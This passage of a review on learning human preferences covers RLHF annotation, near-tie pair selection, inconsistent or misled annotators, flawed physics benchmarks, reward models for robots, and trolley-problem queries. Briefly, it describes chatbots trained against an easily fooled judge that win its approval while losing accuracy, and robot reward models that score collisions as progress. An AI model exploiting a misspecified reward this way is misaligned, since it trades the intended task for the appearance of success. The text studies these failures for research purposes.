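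DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps than with 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full original dataset. Uncertain comparisons were much less of a handicap for reward models than for DPO, and worked about as well as random pairs. Part of the disagreement with Zhao and Jun may therefore come from using the labels for different purposes. A reward model has to rank answers of similar quality, whereas DPO seems to benefit most from a clear contrast.

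The method in the fourth row of the table needs no labels, because it assumes that the larger model's answer is better, and it produced the best chatbot. Human judgement is least necessary for comparisons with wide gaps, so success with them is weak evidence about how to use annotators well. In the other rows, a language model scored each answer separately on four qualities and the answer with the higher average won, so no annotator compared two answers there either.

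Oh and colleagues' active method picks the prompts on which the chatbot's answers vary most, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted gap. With four chatbots of up to 7 billion parameters, it did not consistently beat choosing pairs at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. Melikidze and colleagues also preferred wide gaps, but Oh and colleagues took all the answers from the chatbot being trained, so their gaps were probably smaller. They also estimated the gaps from the chatbot's own probabilities, without a separate reward model.

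The active method did make training more stable in one case. When the smallest Gemma model learned to avoid harmful answers, some runs with random pairs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. Other active methods might do better, since Oh and colleagues tested only one.

None of these four studies showed the selected pairs to people. The stored choices contain real human mistakes, but the experiments can't show whether annotators would find a batch of near ties harder, slower or more tiring to judge than a random batch.

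### Annotators without settled preferences

Near ties are useful only if people have a preference to reveal. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. They used two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rate chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. The same person's ratings of similar items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

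In 44 of the PRISM cases, the exchange was identical. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of these cases to people having no real opinion. In another 14, they think people formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and only one looked like a real but unsettled view. The researchers relied largely on the content to tell having no opinion from forming one on the spot, so these numbers are partly a matter of interpretation.

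Wording also affected people's ratings. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Such errors do not seem to be random, so they would not cancel out across many annotators. People who were more consistent than average rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

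Some of this may be a side effect of the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close majorities, so inconsistency may not account for the whole 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. Age, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't use them to screen for it in advance.

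These are ratings, and people may be more consistent when they compare two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons involve a clear difference in quality and probably reflect stable preferences. Zhao and Jun's rule selects the comparisons least likely to do so. Zhao and Jun's theory assumes that every pair has a true winner, however narrow the margin. If an annotator is choosing at random, the estimated difference stays near zero and the software keeps treating the pair as unresolved. When the difference is small but real, halving it quadruples the number of judgments needed. At some point, the annotator is more likely to remember her last judgment than to make an independent new one.

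### Answers beyond the judge's knowledge

An annotator can also firmly prefer the wrong answer. Suppose a chatbot gives one correct solution to a physics problem and one that is wrong but better written. An annotator spots the error 30% of the time and otherwise picks the better-written answer. The Bradley–Terry rule converts the correct solution's 30% win rate into a score 0.85 below the wrong one's, so the reward model learns that the correct solution is worse. More labels from similar annotators would strengthen the evidence for this wrong ranking. The earlier analysis of chatbot ratings found that people rate longer answers as more factual, so this kind of error is plausible well outside physics.

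Oh and colleagues' experiments show that training chatbots with a judge that is easy to fool can make them much less capable, although the judges were programs rather than people. When a small, older language model chose the preferred answers, it favored some trained chatbots over their untrained versions in more than 90% of comparisons, even though those chatbots had lost over 10 points of accuracy on general benchmarks.

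Checking answers is hard even for specialists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. After the final runs, an automated analysis showed that two of the questions left some conventions unspecified, so the grading key had to allow for more than one choice. An expert comparing answers to such a question could easily mark down a correct answer because it used a different convention from the one they expected.

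Other physics tests had more serious flaws. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review answers in their own subfields that six benchmarks had marked wrong. For the three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, the reviewers blamed the question, the reference solution or the grading in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in the other four. Experts had written the questions for another benchmark, on condensed matter theory, yet the reviewers had to repair 29 of its 50 questions and drop one. After these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on it rose from 61% to 87%.

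For the public exercises, the reviewers looked only at questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong, so they could find correct answers that had been rejected but would have missed any wrong answers that had been accepted. Accepting wrong answers is the greater danger in preference learning, because the chatbot is then trained to repeat them.

### Helping people judge

Expert annotators can judge close comparisons more reliably. Liu and colleagues describe choice rules that multiply the difference between two answers' scores by each annotator's reliability, β, so that software can choose the pair and the annotator together. When the scores differ by 1, an annotator with β = 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. The more reliable annotator's label gives about twice as much information about the weights. When the scores differ by only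 0.2, it gives about eight times as much, so it makes sense to save experts for close comparisons.

However, a low β describes an annotator who guesses, not one who is misled by good writing. Reliability also varies by topic. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, so a developer would need a different specialist for nearly every kind of question.

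Experts aren't always the right annotators, either. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) explains that annotators can stand in for the developer, provide evidence about some fact, or decide on behalf of the public. Experts are needed to judge whether a claim is true, but finding out whether people in general consider an answer offensive requires a representative sample. Coyne therefore recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the annotators, instructions and checks for each.

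Smaller questions of this kind also reduce misunderstandings. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each annotator can be perfectly consistent, so repeating questions won't reveal the problem, but asking about each quality separately would avoid it. The developer then has to decide how to weigh the qualities against each other, which the single comparison was supposed to show.

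Splitting up a long solution is harder. One of Chandra and colleagues' problems is about black holes, and the expected solution is to find a paper on the five-dimensional case, adapt its equations to four dimensions, write a program to solve them and analyse the results. A programmer could check the program, but only someone who knows the field can tell whether the first two steps are right. If they aren't, even a correct program will solve the wrong equations.

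Tools can do some of the checking. Chandra and colleagues rewrote problems whose answers were formulas so that they had numerical answers, which a program could compare with the reference solution. But automatic grading can be wrong. One grader in Ansari and colleagues' review gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference solution was the same value written as √6P/18. Grading errors were common on the two public benchmarks with rule-based graders, but accounted for only three of 22 cases on the third, which also used a language model as a judge.

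All of these graders had a reference solution, which annotators comparing two new answers usually lack. A critique written by another AI could direct them to the line where a derivation goes wrong, which is easier to check than ten pages. But an annotator who can't follow that line has to trust the critique instead of the answer, and the critic will miss any errors that come from misconceptions it shares with the chatbot. A fair test would have annotators compare answers to problems with known solutions, with and without critiques, and would include some critiques that are wrong.

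The easiest remedy is to let people decline to answer. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. They also suggest repeating a few questions to find the topics on which people contradict themselves. Together these would catch many of the ratings of "Hello", but not an annotator who confidently prefers the better-written solution and would choose it again if asked later. Even when people decline, the reward model still scores the answers that nobody could judge.

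## What is missed when only judgeable situations are shown

Many of the remedies described so far avoid asking people about difficult situations. Software selects familiar scenes, removes dangerous movements, or shows only options that some plausible owner would want. This makes the answers more reliable but leaves part of the reward function untested, and a robot may later depend on that part.

### Value systems that agree on ordinary days

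Reddy and colleagues illustrate the danger with the trolley problem, a thought experiment from 1967. A train is about to hit several people, and the driver can divert it onto another track, where it will hit one. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, diverts the train, but a deontologist, who believes some actions are wrong whatever their results, refuses to steer it into a person who was safe.

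Suppose software has to work out which of these value systems a driver holds by asking what she would do:

| People on the current track | People on the other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Diverts | Diverts | Often |
| 0 | 2 | Stays | Stays | Often |
| 1 | 4 | Stays | Stays | Often |
| 5 | 1 | Diverts | Stays | Almost never |

If the software starts by giving each value system a probability of 50%, a thousand answers about the common situations leave both at 50%, because both systems predict the same answers. A single answer about the last situation, from someone who picks the option she prefers 95% of the time, raises the probability of the right system to 95%.

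A pool of ordinary recordings would probably not contain this dilemma. If it occurs in one in 10,000 situations, a pool of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including it. Yet a vehicle fleet that met a million situations a day would face it about 100 times a day, and the fleet's behaviour would depend on a value system that the software had picked by chance.

One rare question may not be enough, either. A driver might be willing to steer the train into somebody only if this saved at least three more lives than it took. She would answer like a consequentialist if killing one person saved five, and like a deontologist if it saved two. The common situations can't reveal this threshold, so the software would need to ask about several dilemmas with different numbers.

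The trolley example is only an illustration, but Reddy and colleagues' car-racing experiment gives some support for asking about unusual behaviour. They removed each of ReQueST's four kinds of query in turn. Performance fell most without the queries about behaviour with a low predicted reward, which showed the car leaving the road as quickly as possible. However, a program supplied the labels, so the result shows only how useful the queries were when answered correctly.

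### Reward models that have seen few failures

If a household robot's owner never sees a collision, the weight on collisions stays at its starting value, which is often zero. A robot that knocks over a lamp then scores as well as one that avoids the lamp, and scores better if knocking it over saves a second.

Tian and colleagues found a similar bias in three reward models that score videos of robots. They used attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites test control programs on real robots. An evaluator scored each attempt from 0 to 100. For each pair of attempts at the same task with different scores, Tian and colleagues checked whether each reward model ranked the two in the same order as the evaluator's scores.

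The three models were trained differently. ReWind was trained on successful demonstrations and on artificial failures made by altering them. GVL used GPT-5 to score the video, without any special training. Dopamine was a vision-language model further trained to estimate progress on a task.

| Task | Pairs in the same order as the evaluator's |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 72% to 77% |
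| Turning objects or pouring | Low to mid 60s |
| Using tools | 52% to 62% |
| Random guessing | 50% |

In a separate test, the researchers instructed their own robot to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the attempt high scores, apparently because it looked like progress.

Harder tasks differ from easy ones in many ways, so the fall in accuracy may not be due to a lack of failure examples. A second experiment tested this more directly by giving GVL examples of failures before it scored new attempts. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where mistakes tend to be obvious, but wasn't enough for tool use.

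The improvement of about 10% on tool use and pouring came only when the examples also included a score for each moment of the failed attempt. No person provided these scores. The software had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set that agreed with the evaluator about which attempt was better. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment doesn't show that seeing one kind of failure helps a model recognise another. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may need less help.

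Tian and colleagues argue that if a designer leaves failures out and relies on the reward model to signal when it is unsure, that signal is extremely hard to get right, because the model has only good behaviour to learn from. To measure how often the model wrongly approves of something, the designer needs examples that it should have rejected.

People can judge many of these failures at a glance, such as a lid hitting a bowl. The experiment is therefore evidence against removing bad behaviour from the data, but not against requiring that people be able to judge what they see. Staging bad behaviour on a real robot may be too dangerous, but some can be recorded when robots fail during routine testing. Researchers often discard these recordings because they want to train robots to imitate successes. Tian and colleagues urge them to keep and share the recordings.

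### Weights that matter only in another room

Some gaps in a reward function are harmless. The robot with four routes couldn't distinguish an owner at 15° from one at 38°, but both wanted the same route.

Now suppose they move house, and the new living room has two routes, one scoring 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for clearance, the other 0.6 and 0.8. The owner at 15° scores the routes at 0.95 and 0.79 and wants the fast one, while the owner at 38° scores them at 0.89 and 0.97 and wants the wide one. A robot that had only the answers from the old house couldn't know which route to take.

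The robot can also fail to learn about a feature that never varied. If no child ever visits the old flat, the robot can serve its owner perfectly for years without learning how far to stay from a toddler. The weight on that distance starts to matter when her sister arrives with a baby.

Information gain treats harmless and harmful gaps alike. With the method of Ellis and colleagues, the designer can base f, the score for how well two sets of weights agree, on behaviour in the place where the robot will work, even if the questions come from somewhere else. The software then picks the query that maximises

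Σ E[P(a | w) P(a | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(a | w)]

The sum runs over the possible answers a, and w and w′ are two random draws from the current posterior. For each answer, the formula gives more influence to pairs of weights that would both have produced it. If a weight makes no difference in the new setting, learning it doesn't raise f, so the software won't select a question just to learn it.

Ellis and colleagues' queries beat information gain in three tests, and in each one the questions and the later use differed:

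- **Artificial options with 15 features.** In the questions, every feature varied around zero. In the new setting, ten of them were always close to −1 or 1.
- **A robot that feeds a patient.** The software had to learn where to hold the spoon. The questions showed one model of robot arm, but the learned reward function was for another.
- **Comments on Reddit.** The questions compared comments on a forum about pet health. The learned weights then had to judge comments on a philosophy forum, using features such as readability, offensiveness and relevance.

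The Reddit test suggests a way to keep questions easy without ignoring hard cases. Most people can compare two comments about a sick cat more easily than two about metaphysics, and software can pick the cat comments that reveal most about what a reader wants from philosophy. But this can't work for a feature that doesn't vary in the easy setting. For example, questions about a flat without children can't show how an owner feels about toddlers.

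The person must also apply the same weights in both places. In the Reddit test this was guaranteed because a program answered all the questions using one set of random weights. But a real reader might insist on short sentences from a vet and tolerate long ones from a philosopher.

### Hypothetical answers and real shocks

When easy questions can't reveal a weight, the system has to ask about the unfamiliar situation, which people usually have to imagine. Their answers may not match what they would do or want if it really happened.

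In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) presented each of 192 students with two cages connected to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After 20 seconds, the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered shocks, but the students didn't know this. Another 83 students read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

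On paper, 34% chose to do nothing and let the five mice receive the shock, compared with 16% in the laboratory. Both groups had also rated the options in ten traditional dilemmas. Their approval of sacrificing one to save several predicted choices on paper but didn't significantly predict choices in the laboratory.

Suppose everyone who acts differently in the laboratory than they said they would switches from doing nothing to pressing the button. Of every 100 people, 34 would say they would do nothing, but 18 of those would press the button. A system that took "I would do nothing" at face value would be wrong about more than half of these people. Answers of "I would press the button" would all be accurate. Asking more people the same hypothetical question wouldn't correct the error, because it always goes in the same direction.

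The study is clearly limited because its victims were mice and students put the chance that no shocks would follow at 55% on average, which made the "real" dilemma partly hypothetical too. The claim that traditional dilemmas fail to predict behaviour is also disputed. In *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, Plunkett and Greene (2019) subtracted each student's rating of one option from their rating of the other. The link between this measure and the laboratory choices fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.077), and the data favoured neither a link nor its absence. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) reject that measure but accept that their study was too small to establish whether the ratings predicted choices on paper better than they predicted real ones.

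Later experiments did find a link. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people decided whether two volunteers would receive a painful electric shock or a third person would instead, and this time the shocks were real. Answers to traditional dilemmas predicted these choices "moderately", according to the paper, though Bostyn, one of the researchers, calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

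In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the tracks in trolley questions with other participants' $1 bonuses. The 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley questions four to five years earlier. Those who had consistently minimised deaths were more likely to minimise the number of lost bonuses. The link held over those years, which suggests that the early answers reflected something stable, although losing a dollar is very different from being hurt.

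An imperfect answer can still be useful if the system doesn't give it too much weight. Suppose a person's hypothetical answer matches what she would want in reality 75% of the time. One answer to the trolley dilemma should raise the system's confidence about what she would want from 50% to 75%, not to 95%. A thousand answers about ordinary situations could not raise it as much.

### Which answer the machine should learn

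People wouldn't always endorse what they do in a real emergency, either. Bostyn and colleagues report that *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) found people more willing to harm others for money in a real situation than in a hypothetical version. Few owners would want a household robot to learn its values from those real choices.

The students in the mouse experiment had 20 seconds to decide and rated their discomfort at 5.3 out of 7 on average. Those who had approved more strongly of sacrificing one to save several in traditional dilemmas had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable. If people's feelings about a choice are a better guide to what they endorse than the choice itself, their ratings of the dilemmas were more useful than the button presses suggest. Researchers could test this by asking people after a real decision how they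 would want a machine to act in their place.

People may also care about things the dilemma leaves out. In the experiment with human volunteers, participants watched the results of their first choice and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more fairly. Others thought suffering alone was worse than suffering in company, or didn't want to be responsible for choosing the victim. A system with weights only for the number of people hurt and for causing harm directly would treat the switches as random mistakes. Adding a feature for who had already received a shock would explain many of them.

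Plunkett and Greene argue that trolley dilemmas are most useful for revealing conflicts within a person's moral thinking, and were never meant to stand in for real emergencies. People reliably approve of diverting a trolley from five people towards one, but disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it, although the numbers are the same. Even if neither answer predicts behaviour, the designer of a preference learner can infer from this contrast that the number of deaths can't be the only feature.

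### Strange situations that people understand

A trolley heading for five people is unrealistic, but people easily understand it. The blurry images between a 5 and a 7 failed because people couldn't tell what they were looking at, not because the images were unrealistic. Realistic situations can also be impossible to understand. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a person may be unable to judge how well a system manages public transport, because the decisions play out over such a long time.

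| | People understand what happens | People don't understand what happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Realistic** | Two routes past a sofa | Years of decisions about a bus network |
| **Unrealistic** | A trolley heading for five people | A blur between a 5 and a 7 |

A penalty on unlikely situations, like ReQueST's λ, applies to the whole bottom row, so it discourages the trolley question as well as the blur. It does nothing about the bus network. If the aim is to get meaningful answers, the software should instead test whether people understand the situations. For example, it could ask people to describe what happens in each option before they choose, and discard the questions they describe wrongly.

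By this standard, it may be acceptable to ask people to choose between repeatedly hitting another car and leaving the road to drive backwards, a question that Katz and colleagues wanted to avoid. This is because drivers know what a crash is, even though they rarely consider such a choice.

Understanding a situation has to include believing its stated consequences. Suppose a consequentialist thinks there is only a 15% chance that a man's body would stop a trolley heading for five people. By her estimate, pushing him would save 0.75 lives on average and kill one person, so she refuses, and the software wrongly classifies her as a deontologist. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises the habit of labelling "do something" answers as utilitarian (a form of consequentialism) and "do nothing" answers as deontological.

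Implausible details seem to affect people's answers. Körner and Deutsch (2022), in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, cite research in which people were less willing to break moral rules when a dilemma's options and consequences were implausible. In another study they cite, about a third of participants found the trolley dilemma amusing, and about two-thirds found the footbridge version so. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* suggests that unusual scenarios may also stop people from thinking as they normally would.

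Körner and Deutsch's solution is to use rare situations that really happened. In one, the head of a French medical agency must decide in 2007 whether to test a new definition of death for organ donors. The new definition would provide many more organs, but a few people who could have been revived would die. In two studies with 789 people in total, participants found such cases more realistic, less absurd and more engaging than the usual dilemmas.

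Some of the cases also reverse the usual roles of action and inaction. For example, the deontological choice may be to pay a ransom for ten hostages, even though refusing would benefit more people overall. Someone who prefers to do nothing would look like a deontologist in the trolley dilemma but not in this one. A system that asks about both could distinguish reluctance to act from a refusal to sacrifice people.
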